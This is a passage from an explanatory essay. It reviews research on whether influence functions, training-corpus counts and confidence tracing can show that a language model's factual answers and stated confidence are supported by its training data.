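| All 365 million training passages | BM25 | 0.687 | 84.5% | 0.83 |
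| | Gecko | 0.636 | 82.6% | 0.54 |
| | TrackStar | 0.338 | 51.5% | 2.11 |

Chang and colleagues (2025) found that BM25 was much better than TrackStar at finding passages that entail the fact, but TrackStar's passages had more than twice the effect on the model. They also tested Wikipedia sentences annotated as stating each fact. A training step on one of these sentences raised the answer's probability by only 0.52 points, so even a flawless search for the fact would have returned sentences with less effect than TrackStar's. They concluded that a passage can imply a fact without being among the passages that most influence the model to produce it.

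The second measure somewhat favours TrackStar because it closely resembles what TrackStar computes. Both concern the effect of a training step at the end of training. The measure is therefore good for identifying which examples would change the finished model's answer, but less reliable for finding the examples the model learned that answer from.

The comparison also includes facts the model never learned. The model gave the wrong answer for 1,592 of the 5,415 facts, or 29 percent, and for these TrackStar had to retrieve passages that would push the model towards an answer it hadn't given. TrackStar's success rate on facts the model did know could be higher than 51.5 percent.

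### Why a passage without the answer can score highly

A model can often guess a fact from what it knows about the names and the relation in the question. The answer to many questions about a person's language is "English", and a first name can suggest a country. Text that teaches these regularities raises the probability of the right answer without stating the fact. Chang and colleagues call such regularities priors.

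In the clearest example, the model was asked where Alemayehu Shumye died and correctly answered "Addis Ababa". TrackStar's top passage was a biography of Alemayehu Mariam, a political scientist in California, and it contains nothing about Shumye. The model may have associated the first name with Ethiopia and named its capital.

Partial matches of this kind were common. Among facts whose two entities appeared together in 100 to 1,000 training passages, close to 40 percent of TrackStar's top-ten passages entailed the fact, and another 40 percent matched at least part of one entity's name. Across all facts, 62 percent of the top passages contained at least part of the answer. Rarer facts had more partial matches, as expected if the model guessed more often.

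Passages that entail the fact also became less common for facts with at least 10,000 joint mentions. Some of the questions about these facts were defective, such as one asking which country "City" is in. Saturation may explain other cases. For example, when the question was about the Munich Symphony Orchestra's country, the top passage described a recording by an orchestra in Amsterdam.

A passage can also give good evidence for an answer without entailing it. For a question about the native language of Carel Steven Adama van Scheltema, the top passage gave his birthplace as Amsterdam, which is strong but not conclusive evidence for "Dutch". Other top passages were plainly irrelevant. For a question about where Cadillac was founded, the top passage was an advertisement for a podcast about 1990s nostalgia.

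A check that accepts only passages stating the claim would reject the biography, the birthplace and the podcast alike. Yet the biography suggests that the model guessed, the birthplace gives it some entitlement to confidence, and the podcast shows only that the search went wrong. Someone would have to judge how strongly each passage supports the answer, which is much harder to automate than checking whether a sentence contains a date.

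Chang and colleagues also traced the 1,592 model answers that were marked wrong. For 28.5 percent of these, at least one of the top ten passages entailed the model's answer. Many of these answers were correct alternatives to the one in the answer key. For example, the key listed Ricky Gervais as a comedian, and the model called him an actor.

The model answered about 71 percent of the questions correctly. If TrackStar finds an entailing passage for 51.5 percent of correct answers and 28.5 percent of incorrect ones, finding one raises the chance that an answer is correct from 71 to roughly 81 percent, and finding none lowers it to roughly 62 percent. The true difference between the two rates could be larger, because the 51.5 percent figure comes from all the correct answers in the key, including those the model missed. Correcting the answer key would probably widen the difference too. At the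 measured rates, though, a stated confidence of 0.95 would be too high even when TrackStar finds an entailing passage.

### Larger models, and answers that need reasoning

TrackStar's results improved as models grew from 154 million to 8 billion parameters, and as each model was trained on more data. Chang and colleagues infer that better models rely more on passages that imply the fact. If that trend continued, the third premise would be more accurate for current models than for those tested.

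The results are less encouraging for the largest models studied in this line of work. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, applied EK-FAC to two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. For each answer, they ranked the same 5 million 512-token pieces of pretraining text by influence and looked for the answer in the top 500. They found it for 55 percent of the factual questions with the smaller model and 30 percent with the larger one.

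The fall from 55 to 30 percent probably doesn't mean that larger models rely less on text that states the fact. Ruis and colleagues asked the 35-billion-parameter model about more obscure facts, such as the year the Beinecke Library opened. They searched only a sample of the training data, which may not have contained some of the answers. They also chose the questions so that each model got half of them wrong. And with 40 factual questions per model, the underlying rates could plausibly be anywhere from 40 to 69 percent for the smaller model and from 18 to 45 percent for the larger.

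Some of the passages that gradient-based attribution found would have been hard to find with a word search, because the answers were often in other languages, such as Spanish and Portuguese. BM25, a word-search method, can match an English query to such a passage only through names and numbers, while a gradient can reflect representations that the two languages share inside the model.

The results for reasoning were quite different. Ruis and colleagues asked the models to do two-step arithmetic, find the slope of a line between two points, or solve simple equations. They found the answer in the top 500 documents for 7.4 percent of the smaller model's questions and none of the larger model's. They counted an answer as present even when its steps appeared in separate documents, such as 7 − 4 = 3 in one and 3 × 7 = 21 in another. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, such steps appeared elsewhere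 in the sample but did not rank highly.

The influential documents usually showed how to do the calculation. For the slope questions, they included a JavaScript function that divides the difference in *y* by the difference in *x* and a multiple-choice problem about the same formula. Documents that explained the method were among the 100 most influential documents for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger. A document that influenced one slope answer also tended to influence the others, even when the numbers differed. Factual questions mostly had no such overlap.

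The models could instead have learned the answers from rare documents that the sample missed, in which case the general documents would have ranked highest only because more influential ones were missing. Ruis and colleagues consider this unlikely, partly because the sums were so simple and partly because the overlap mostly disappeared for control questions that looked similar but required no reasoning.

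These results confirm for real models what the addition example suggested, that a model can answer correctly when no influential document contains the answer. Documents that teach the right method can show that the model had a sound method available, but not that it carried out the method correctly this time. The same documents rank highly for every slope question, so they would presumably also rank highly when the model gets the subtraction wrong. A developer who accepted them as support would still need to check the working.

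### Removing the sentences and training again

All the tests of factual questions described so far treat sentences that state a fact as the right thing to find. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested whether models needed those sentences, and whether influence functions could find them when they did. They trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on two sources: 5.6 billion tokens from Common Corpus, a collection of openly licensed text, and 4.8 billion tokens from Wikipedia. The experiment had five steps:

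1. They took 7,731 facts that link two entities, such as Warsaw and Poland, and kept those whose entities appeared together in at least ten sentences of the corpus.
2. They trained a model on the whole corpus and tested it with multiple-choice questions. The model counted as knowing a fact only if it ranked the correct option first for three different wordings.
3. For every fact the model knew, they removed all sentences that named both entities. They also removed sentences that named only one of them, unless that entity appeared in 30,000 sentences or more. Removing every mention of France, for instance, would have changed the corpus too much.
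4. They trained a second model on the remaining text, from the same initial parameters.
5. For the facts that only the first model knew, they ranked training sentences by influence and counted how many of the top ten named both entities.

In the fifth step, they ranked sentences by the difference between their influence on a true statement and on a false version of it, such as "Paris is in Germany". This is the contrast suggested earlier for the moon's diameter.

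| | Common Corpus | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Facts with at least ten joint mentions | 601 | 3,221 |
| Facts the first model knew | 113 | 659 |
| Of these, facts the second model still knew | 61 | 398 |
| Of these, facts the second model did not know | 52 | 261 |
| Facts only the second model knew | 30 | 158 |
| Best share of top-ten sentences naming both entities | 35% | 26% |

Most of the sentences in even the best method's top ten didn't name both entities. The test was also easier than a search of the full corpus, because Sindlinger and colleagues ranked all the sentences they had removed for the fact in question but only 5 million of the rest, about 3 percent of each corpus.

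They then examined the top sentences for the Wikipedia model, using K-FAC, a close relative of EK-FAC. Of the top ten sentences for each fact, 66 percent named only one of the fact's two entities, such as Paris or France, and 19 percent named both. At most 19 percent therefore stated the fact, and the share may be lower because a sentence can mention Paris and France without saying that one is the capital of the other. A smaller number contained the relation with the wrong entity, such as "capital of" beside "Germany", or with no entity.

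About 22 percent of the top sentences were fragments without a verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues attribute these to scaling every gradient to the same length, which gives a single name a lot of weight in a very short text. Without that scaling, long passages rank highest instead, so either choice distorts the ranking for reasons unrelated to what the model learned.

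### Facts that survived without their sentences

More surprisingly, the second model still learned most of the facts without the sentences naming both entities. It learned 54 percent of the facts that the first model had learned from Common Corpus and 60 percent of those from Wikipedia, so these facts could be learned without any such sentence.

The filter may have missed support for some of the surviving facts. It searched for known aliases, but a name can have unlisted spellings. A model can also infer a fact from other facts. Akyürek and colleagues give the example of learning that Barack Obama was born in Hawaii from a sentence saying he was born in Honolulu. That sentence and one placing Honolulu in Hawaii together give good support for the claim, but neither states it.

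Guessing probably explains many of the rest. If a person's name appeared in fewer than 30,000 sentences, the filter removed every sentence it could find with that name, even those that mentioned nothing else of interest. A second model that still gives the right birthplace must be using something like the sound of the name, the popularity of the answer, or text that the filter missed. The questions offered 5 to 60 options, which makes it much easier to guess correctly than if the model had to answer freely.

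When a fact survives, the examples that support the answer may therefore have had no effect on it. The corpus contained at least ten sentences naming both entities, and some of them probably stated the fact. Someone searching the corpus would conclude that the answer was well supported, but a retraining test would show that none of those sentences made a difference to the choice. If the second model was guessing, the first might have been guessing too, like a person who has good evidence but doesn't use it.

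The first model might equally have relied on the sentences that state the fact, even though it could have guessed the answer without them. Removing all of those sentences would then leave its answer unchanged, so we couldn't tell that it had relied on them. Removal avoids this problem only if the model has no other way to reach the same answer.

The test also records which option came first, but not by how much. A model might give "Poland" a probability of 0.9 with the sentences and 0.4 without them, and the fact would count as surviving in both cases. As Sindlinger and colleagues acknowledge, a reduced preference can still be a preference. Whether the model is entitled to its confidence depends more on that difference than on which answer it chooses. The name alone might justify a confidence of 0.4, while the other 0.5 would need the sentences. An experiment on confidence should therefore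 measure how far the probability falls, not just how the options rank.

The filtering also can't account for every fact that disappeared. The second Wikipedia model lost 261 facts but gained 158 that the first hadn't known. Sindlinger and colleagues suggest that some gains came from removing competing answers, so that without "Warsaw" in the training data, the model could answer "Prague" for the capital of the Czech Republic. But they trained each model only once, with the data in a different order, so some facts would have been gained and others lost by chance. If chance caused all the gains and an equal number of losses, the filtering would account for only about 100 of the 261 losses. Many of the facts in the influence test might then have been lost for reasons unrelated to the missing sentences, and no method could have found the cause among those sentences.

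### Tests that make word matching harder

If most tests of fact tracing reward shared words, BM25's lead may be due more to the tests than to weaknesses in attribution methods. *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) criticizes earlier benchmarks on these grounds. It replaces an entity in the supporting passages with a related but incorrect one, such as Google in place of Microsoft. The passages still give the model consistent, though false, information to learn, but they are harder to find by matching words.

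Most gradient methods then did better than BM25. On Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, cosine similarity between gradients had an MRR of 0.970, compared with 0.826 for BM25. The gradient method's top 50 results contained 63 percent of the supporting passages, and BM25's contained 31 percent. Jiao and colleagues also report that retraining without the passages that attribution methods identified changed the models' factual answers more than retraining without those the baselines chose.

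The choice of method still mattered a lot. On the same model, an unscaled product of gradients had an MRR of only 0.303. Comparing the model's internal representations of the texts doesn't estimate influence, yet it found almost exactly as many supporting passages as the best gradient method. A method can therefore beat BM25 on this test by recognising similar meaning, without identifying what caused the answer.

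*DataDignity* (Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier, 2026) made the task harder in another way. The researchers trained nine open-weight models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on 3,537 invented encyclopedia articles and then asked the models about the details. For each article they also wrote "anti-documents", which keep the topic, the name and much of the wording but omit or change the facts needed to answer the questions. An anti-document on the moon might describe its craters and orbit but leave out its diameter. A search that relies on resemblance will rank such a page almost as highly as the real source.

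They measured recall at 10, the percentage of answers for which a true source appeared in the top ten. The best of eleven existing search methods averaged 37.3 percent across the nine models and five ways of asking the questions. A ranker they trained to separate true sources from look-alikes reached 52.2 percent. It raised recall from 55.7 to 77.2 percent for plainly worded questions and from 12.0 to 17.7 percent for indirect ones.

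All eleven baselines were retrievers, which compare texts, so the experiment doesn't show how influence functions would have handled the anti-documents. The trained ranker isn't an influence function either. It can use the model's internal states, but it is trained to find the document that contains the answer, whether or not that document caused the model to give that answer. Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier caution against treating a high rank as a definitive causal claim.

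The ranker could still help with one part of a confidence check by distinguishing a page that states the moon's diameter from one that only discusses the moon. To build it for a real corpus, a developer would need many answers whose sources were known. These are easy to produce with invented articles, but harder to find for real facts, which usually come from many pages at once.

### Missing support or missing dependence

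Influential passages often don't state the fact, and this has two possible explanations. The attribution methods may be missing the passages that taught the model the fact. Or the methods may be accurate, because models learn many facts, or at least learn to answer questions about them, mainly from text that doesn't state them.

The first explanation must be at least partly true. With the same model and training corpus, Chang and colleagues raised the MRR from 0.003 to 0.252 just by scaling gradients to equal length, and the rest of TrackStar's corrections raised it to 0.338. The supporting passages were already in the corpus, but poorer scoring had ranked them too low. The podcast ranked first for Cadillac is very unlikely to have been the source of the model's answer.

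Sindlinger and colleagues' grammar experiments provide more direct evidence. When they removed sentences with words such as "himself" and "herself", the model's accuracy at choosing the right one fell from 75 to 50 percent, the level of guessing, so the model needed those sentences. Yet they made up only 30 percent of the best influence method's top ten, compared with all of BM25's. Some of the influence method's other top choices, such as "the boy hurt his knee", may have helped the model match pronouns to nouns, but they weren't enough without the sentences it had ranked lower.

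The second explanation has support too. Models still got more than half of the known facts right after the sentences stating them were removed from the training data, and passages that state a fact affect a finished model less than the ones TrackStar selects. Models can clearly get some facts right by relying on names and common answers. However, the filtering evidence comes only from small models, and multiple-choice questions encourage guessing. Chang and colleagues' results suggest that larger models depend more on passages that entail the fact.

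The low scores in the filtering experiment don't show which of the two is correct. Sindlinger and colleagues ran the influence test only on facts that the second model had lost, so in principle something they removed had mattered. But they had removed many sentences naming just one of the entities along with those naming both, and then counted only sentences naming both as successes. Some of the apparent misses may have been sentences the model needed. Removing the two kinds separately, with several training runs for each, would show which kind a fact depends on.

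From the evidence, I think each explanation holds for some facts, and the proposal needs a way to tell them apart. Suppose the top ten passages for the moon's diameter only mention other moons or list four-digit distances. That ranking could arise in two ways. If the method is accurate, the model was guessing and its confidence of 0.95 is unwarranted. If the method missed the pages that state the figure, the confidence may be well deserved.

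The third premise is therefore false as a general claim. In the most detailed test at scale, a passage entailing the fact was among the ten most influential about half the time. For arithmetic, the influential documents show the method but almost never contain the answer. Finding a highly ranked passage that states the claim still has some value, because that is what the proposal is meant to find, but failing to find one is only weak evidence that the model guessed.

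A developer could avoid part of the problem by first using BM25, or a ranker trained on look-alike documents, to find the pages that state the claim. The developer would then need influence scores only to test whether those pages contributed more to "3,475 kilometres" than to "3,275 kilometres", and more than similar pages that leave the diameter out. This would be easier than using the scores to find the source among hundreds of millions of passages, but it wouldn't solve the problems of fidelity or redundancy.

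## Counting support in the training corpus

Influence scores take a lot of computation, and the highest-scoring pages often don't state the fact. Searching the training corpus for the claim takes less computation and doesn't use the model. If many pages give the moon's diameter as 3,475 kilometres, a confident answer at least agrees with text the model trained on. If no page does, the model was probably guessing.

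Counting allows a direct test of the fourth premise, that support in the training data warrants confidence. Researchers can count the support for thousands of answers and check whether the well-supported ones are right more often. They can't tell from the counts which pages produced an answer.

### Searching trillions of tokens

Reading the whole corpus for every claim would be far too slow. *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by sorting the corpus in advance, using a structure called a suffix array. The paper's example is the string "aabaca". A suffix is everything from one position to the end, so this string has six, which in alphabetical order are "a", "aabaca", "abaca", "aca", "baca" and "ca". Every occurrence of a search term begins a suffix, and sorting puts those suffixes next to each other. To count the letter "a", the program finds the first and last suffixes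 that start with it, which mark a block of four. Because the list is in order, the program can halve the search range at each step, so finding each end of the block takes only about 40 steps in a list of a trillion entries.

The real index sorts tokens instead of letters and takes 7 bytes per token, or about 10 terabytes for 1.4 trillion tokens. Counting a phrase takes less than 20 milliseconds on average and needs no GPU. TrackStar's gradient index took about 540 bytes per token and depends on the model's parameters. The same suffix array works for every model trained on the text, because it is built from the text alone.

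*OLMoTrace* uses this engine to search all 4.6 trillion tokens of training data behind an OLMo 2 model, including the post-training data. It finds the longest stretches of a response that appear word for word in the data and keeps the most distinctive, up to one for every 20 tokens of the response. It then retrieves up to ten documents for each stretch and ranks them with BM25. Finding the matches and retrieving the documents took 4.46 seconds for responses averaging 458 tokens.

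The developers warn users not to treat the documents as causes of the response or as evidence for it, because a page may repeat a claim only to deny it. The selection also favours long, unusual phrases, so it can drop a short date or number, which is often the part of an answer that most needs checking.

The absence of an exact match is even weaker evidence. In *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection*, Zhang, Gotti and colleagues (2025) found that 44 percent of the five-token sequences in the questions of NQ-Open, a standard question-answering benchmark, never appeared in a corpus of 1.3 trillion tokens. Most attempts to measure support therefore use a looser test, the co-occurrence count, which is the number of passages that mention both entities in a claim.

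### Rare facts and wrong answers

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, tested whether this count predicts accuracy. For the question "In what city was the poet Dante born?", for example, they counted the training documents that mention both Dante and Florence, using software that links different spellings of a name to the same entity. The largest BLOOM model, with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25 percent of trivia questions correctly when around ten documents mentioned both the subject of the question and its answer, and more than 55 percent when ten thousand did. People with the relevant text in front of them did best on the questions with the fewest documents, so those questions were not simply harder.

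Kandpal and colleagues also trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model twice, the second time without the relevant documents for a sample of questions. Accuracy fell most on questions that originally had many relevant documents. Both models did badly on questions that had few. This is good evidence that the documents, at least as a group, helped cause the correct answers.

Co-occurrence is a rough measure of support. When the researchers read one randomly chosen document for each of 300 questions, 33 percent contained enough information to answer the question and another 27 percent contained something relevant. A count of a thousand might mean about 330 documents that state the fact. The count also doesn't translate directly into a confidence level. Even with ten thousand co-occurrence documents per question, BLOOM's accuracy was far below the 95 percent needed to justify a stated confidence of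 0.95, and the smallest BLOOM model was less than a quarter as accurate as the largest on the best-documented questions.

A bigger difficulty is that Kandpal and colleagues counted documents linking each question to its *correct* answer, while someone checking a model has only the answer the model gave. If the model says that Dante died in Florence, the count of documents linking Dante to Florence will be very high, although he died in Ravenna. The finding that models do better on well-documented facts therefore doesn't show that an answer with a high count is likely to be right.

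### Why facts seen once predict errors

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) proves that thin support leads to errors even if the corpus contains no falsehoods. The theorem covers arbitrary facts, such as what someone had for lunch last Tuesday, which nobody could work out from other facts. It uses an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing. If one in five mentions of such facts in a corpus is of a fact mentioned only once, about one in five mentions in new text will be of a fact the corpus doesn't contain.

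A model that reproduces the statistics of the text must therefore give about a fifth of its probability, when it generates facts of this kind, to facts it has never seen. It has no way to tell which unseen statements are true, and the false ones vastly outnumber the true ones. Nearly all of that probability goes to plausible falsehoods, which researchers call hallucinations. With at least 99 percent probability,

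hallucination rate ≥ *M* − miscalibration − 300 × (facts / possible hallucinations) − 7/√*n*

where *n* is the number of training documents, each with at most one such fact, and *M* is the number of facts that appear exactly once, divided by *n*. Suppose there are 100 million documents, *M* is 0.2, the miscalibration is 0.02 and there are a million possible falsehoods for every fact. The bound is then 0.2 − 0.02 − 0.0003 − 0.0007, so about 18 percent of the facts the model generates will be false.

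For birthdays this bound is useless. Each person has only 364 wrong dates, so the third term is 300/364, or 0.82, and the bound falls below zero. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, proved a version that handles such cases and also allows for questions and for "I don't know" as an answer:

error rate ≥ *S* − 2/*E* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − *δ*

*S* is the share of the *N* training examples whose question appears exactly once with an answer, *E* is the number of wrong answers available, and *δ* is the miscalibration. With *S* at 0.2, *δ* at 0.02 and 100 million examples, the bound for birthdays is about 16 percent. With one million examples it drops to about 6 percent, because the square-root term grows to 0.12. The proof uses the model as a classifier that accepts a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above a threshold. The model's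 error rate must be at least about twice the classifier's, minus small corrections, and no classifier can recognise a birthday it has no information about.

Kalai and colleagues summarise the result by saying that if 20 percent of birthday facts appear once, a model should get at least 20 percent of birthdays wrong. But *S* is a share of mentions, which can be quite different from the share of distinct facts. If 20 percent of birthdays appear once and the rest appear ten times each, the once-seen birthdays make up only 2.4 percent of mentions.

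The theorems are also easy to misapply to stated confidence, because they use "calibration" to mean that the model generates statements about as often as they occur in real text, not that its stated confidence matches its accuracy. A model that guesses a birthday and gives its guess a probability of 1/365 still adds to the error rate in the theorems, although its stated confidence is correct. Kalai and colleagues point out that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, which have had no post-training. A system that looked up answers in a database and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate.

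A larger corpus alone can't eliminate a model's errors as long as the model gives probability to statements outside its training data. One of Kalai and Vempala's bounds weakens as the corpus grows, which left open the possibility that a large enough corpus would eliminate hallucination. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, proved a bound without this weakness under the same assumptions.

A confidence check can use these results to identify which kinds of fact deserve suspicion, but not to show that a particular answer is wrong. A model may recall a birthday perfectly after seeing it once, and the predicted errors come from birthdays it never saw. Kalai and Vempala also found no statistical reason for a model to hallucinate about facts that tend to appear more than once, or about arithmetic.

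### Word counts as a warning sign

Zhang and colleagues tested whether simple counts could identify wrong answers. They used RedPajama-INCITE, a family of open models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, and searched the 1.3 trillion tokens of RedPajama's training data. For each question, they counted how often its sequences of one to five tokens appeared in the data. For the answers, which were usually much shorter, they counted sequences of one or two tokens and the answer as a whole.

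AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. By this measure, the counts for the questions reached about 0.6 on two question sets, TriviaQA and NQ-Open. On a third, where the model could copy the answer from a passage it was given, the counts showed no relation to accuracy. The probability the model gave its own answer did better on all three.

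Adding the counts to the token probabilities helped a little. On TriviaQA, the accuracy of a small decision tree that classified answers as right or wrong rose from 75.8 to 77.8 percent. On NQ-Open, the same kind of tree improved from 55.2 to 73.3 percent, but that overstates the benefit because a simple cut-off on token probability already scored 64.2 percent. Part of the gain also came from catching outputs in which the model repeated the quiz's question label instead of answering.

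None of these counts measures support for a claim. For the moon question, they would show how common the words of the question are and how common "3,475 kilometres" is, but not whether the two ever appear together.

### Names that never appear together

*QuCo-RAG* (Min, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses counts from the training corpus to decide when a model should look something up. Before the model answers, the system counts how often the entities in the question appear in the corpus, and searches Wikipedia if the average is below 1,000. As the model writes, a small extraction model breaks each sentence into triplets of subject, relation and object. If the subject and object never occur within 1,000 tokens of each other in the corpus, the system searches again and has the model rewrite the sentence.

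In one example, the model had to name the mother of the director of the film *Polish-Russian War*. It correctly identified the director as Xawery Żuławski but gave his mother as "Anna Żuławski". These two names never appear together in the corpus, so the system searched for "Xawery Żuławski mother" and the model corrected its answer to Małgorzata Braunek.

Min and colleagues tested three OLMo 2 models on two sets of questions that require combining several facts, HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA. Their system's answers exactly matched the answer key 5 to 12 percentage points more often than those of the best competing method. The largest gain was for the 13-billion-parameter model on 2WikiMultihopQA, from 29.7 to 41.7 percent. Removing the co-occurrence check lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's score by 5.1 points on the same questions.

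Some of that improvement probably came from better searches rather than better error detection. After a warning, the system searches for the subject and relation, leaving out the doubtful answer. In the film example, two competing systems searched for a director the model had invented and found nothing useful.

In a separate error analysis, Min and colleagues took 200 wrong answers from each set of questions, had GPT-5.2 mark the hallucinated sentences, and counted how many the check had flagged.

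| | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated sentences | 183 | 202 |
| Caught by the co-occurrence check | 95 (52%) | 95 (47%) |
| Missed | 88 | 107 |
| Missed because the names co-occur but the relation is wrong | 60 (68% of misses) | 63 (59% of misses) |
| Caught after adding a relation check | 149 (81%) | 156 (77%) |
| Searches per question, without and with the relation check | 2.70 and 3.74 | 2.43 and 3.68 |

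Most of the misses were errors like placing Dante's death in Florence. The relation check catches many of them by also searching for the subject, relation and object as a single phrase, which requires 39 to 51 percent more searches.

The analysis didn't measure false alarms, because it covered only hallucinated sentences from wrong answers. Nobody can say how likely a flagged sentence is to be false without knowing how often the check flags true ones. Suppose 200 of 1,000 sentences are false and the check flags half of them. If it also flags 5 percent of the true sentences, 71 percent of the flagged sentences are false. If it flags 30 percent of the true sentences, that share falls to 29 percent.

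The number of searches suggests that the true figure may be closer to the second case. On 2WikiMultihopQA, the co-occurrence check triggered 1.68 searches per question with the 7-billion-parameter model, while a competing method that searched after every sentence made 4.96. If the answers were of similar length, the check flagged about a third of all sentences, although the wrong answers contained only about one hallucinated sentence each. This is a rough guess, because the system may have corrected other errors, which would then be missing from the sample of wrong answers.

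The relation check probably produces many more false alarms. The extraction model splits "Kumbasaram was released in 2017", a sentence about an Indian film, into "Kumbasaram", "released in" and "2017". Joined, these omit "was", so they wouldn't match even a page containing the original sentence. A check that flagged 80 percent of sentences at random would also catch about 80 percent of the hallucinations.

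Min and colleagues argue that a false alarm does little harm, since it only leads to an unnecessary search. That is reasonable for their purpose, but it would be a poor reason to lower the model's confidence, because each false alarm would then make a correct answer look doubtful.

### Reconciling the two results

Zhang and colleagues found token probabilities more useful than counts, whereas Min and colleagues' count-based system beat methods that used token probabilities and other signals from inside the model. The two studies measured different things. Zhang and colleagues counted the words of the question and the answer separately and scored how well the counts ranked short answers. Min and colleagues counted pairs of names and scored the final answers after a search. A signal that ranks answers poorly can still be useful for triggering searches, particularly when an unnecessary search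 does little harm.

Token probabilities also seem less reliable for longer answers. In *Can Your Uncertainty Scores Detect Hallucinated Entity?*, Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues (2025) found that 15 percent of the 18,785 words and short phrases they labelled in 157 biographies written by ChatGPT were hallucinated. Token probability detected these with an AUROC of only 0.57, while the best of five methods, which took more account of context, reached 0.78. But the probabilities came from Llama 3, so they didn't measure ChatGPT's confidence in what it had written.

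On this evidence, token probability is a reasonable guide to whether a short answer is right but a weak guide to which name in a long answer is wrong. A co-occurrence count may be better at identifying the wrong name. A fair test would score the same claims with both measures and include many correct claims.

### When familiar names mislead

High co-occurrence can itself make a model overconfident. In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) trained small models on profiles of invented people whose surnames partly predicted other details, such as birth city. As the surnames became more predictive, the models made confident mistakes about people they had never seen, and standard hallucination detection methods worked less well. Training the models to say "I don't know" about unfamiliar people also became less effective. Models with up to a billion parameters did no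 better than smaller ones.

Wang and colleagues then tested GPT-5 and three other large models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. For each answer, they measured overlap by dividing the number of Wikipedia articles that mention both the question's entity and the answer's entity by the number that mention either. If one name appears in 100 articles, another in 200 and both in 50, the overlap is 50/250, or 0.2. Even when the answers were wrong, greater overlap came with higher stated confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, and with a larger share of ten attempts giving the same answer. For the two smaller models, most detection methods did barely better than chance on the answers with the most overlap.

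The co-occurrence count is an awkward measure of support because it rises both when many pages state a fact and when the names merely appear together often. The second case encourages the unjustified confidence that the check should catch. A count of zero is therefore more informative than a high count, provided that the search would have found the claim if it were there.

### Aliases and copies

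That condition often fails. Min and colleagues' search requires exact spellings, so it can miss a page about "New York City" when the model writes "NYC". Numbers are harder to match, since pages may give the moon's diameter as "3,475 km", "3474.8 kilometres" or "2,159 miles". Kandpal and colleagues' linking software handles names better, but they still discarded every question with a count of zero because they assumed the software had made a mistake. Those questions came with correct answers, and a rule that treats a count of zero as a sign of hallucination would have flagged all of those answers.

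Copies raise the count without adding independent evidence, but they may still help the model remember the fact. In simulations, *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) found that hallucination rose roughly in line with the share of facts seen only once. Giving extra weight to 312 training examples, about 6 percent of the corpus, halved the hallucination rate in some cases, although it made the model less calibrated in Kalai and Vempala's sense. A raw count that includes copies may therefore predict what a model will recall better than a count of independent sources, which is the better guide to whether the claim is true. Removing duplicates before training brings the two counts closer together.

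Popular falsehoods easily pass a counting test, and even corrections add to their count. A page explaining that the Great Wall is *not* visible from the moon mentions both entities, so it counts as support for the false claim. The theorems don't solve this problem either, because, as Das and Srivastava note, Kalai and Vempala's framework has no separate notion of truth and treats any statement the source could produce as a fact.

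### Borrowing another model's corpus

Counting may work for models whose training data is secret, which is a practical advantage over influence scores. Min and colleagues used OLMo 2's corpus as a substitute for the unknown data behind several other models. On 2WikiMultihopQA, their system beat the best competing method by 14.1 points for Qwen2.5-32B and by 8.7 points for GPT-5-chat. Large corpora draw on many of the same sources, so a pair of names rare in one will usually be rare in another. Kandpal and colleagues ranked trivia questions by the number of relevant documents in each of five corpora and found correlations of 0.87 to 0.97 between the rankings.

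Those correlations exclude questions with zero counts, so they don't show that the corpora agree about which pairs are missing altogether. A single specialist website could determine whether an obscure fact appears in a corpus at all. The substitute corpus may also end earlier than the model's training data, in which case a correct statement about a recent event would get a count of zero.

A corpus used as a substitute for the model's training data can show that a claim is well documented or that its subject is obscure. But we can only guess whether the model trained on the supporting pages and, if it did, whether it used them.

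The fourth premise therefore holds only in a weak form. Models are more accurate about well-documented facts, so a lack of support is a reason for doubt when the answer couldn't have come from reasoning. But a high co-occurrence count doesn't warrant high confidence. A developer could get a more useful count by taking the passages that mention both entities, using a language model to separate those that state the claim from those that deny it or merely mention the names, and grouping copies together. The developer could then measure, on questions with known answers, how often the model being evaluated is right when five independent sources state its answer and none deny it. If the figure were 80 percent, a stated confidence of 95 percent on similar questions would be too high, regardless of how many pages mentioned both names.

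## Tracing a stated confidence to its training data

The number of training pages that state an answer gives some idea of how much confidence the answer deserves, but it doesn't explain why the model stated the confidence it did. If a model gives the Moon's diameter as "3,475 kilometres" and its confidence as "0.95", different training examples may have caused the two outputs. The model may have learned the diameter from astronomy pages and the 0.95 from post-training conversations in which an assistant always sounds sure.

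A model's stated confidence can match the support in its training data by accident. If a model writes "0.95" after every answer, its confidence will look well founded when the answer is the moon's diameter, which thousands of pages state. Tracing the diameter to those pages won't reveal this habit, so someone has to trace the 0.95 as well.

### How TracVC works

Xia and colleagues developed a method called TracVC, short for "Tracing Verbalized Confidence", for this purpose. It starts with the two prompts described earlier, which ask for an answer and then for the probability that the answer is correct. It then takes three steps:

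1. BM25 retrieves ten "content" examples, which share words with the question and answer, and ten "confidence" examples, which share words with the second prompt and the stated number. It searches the pretraining and post-training data separately.
2. The method computes a gradient for each example and another for the whole exchange, including both the answer and the stated number. An example's influence score is the cosine similarity between the two gradients, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular.
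3. It compares every content example with every confidence example and counts how often each kind has the higher score.

The result is the content-over-confidence ratio:

ratio = pairs in which the content example scores higher / pairs in which the confidence example scores higher

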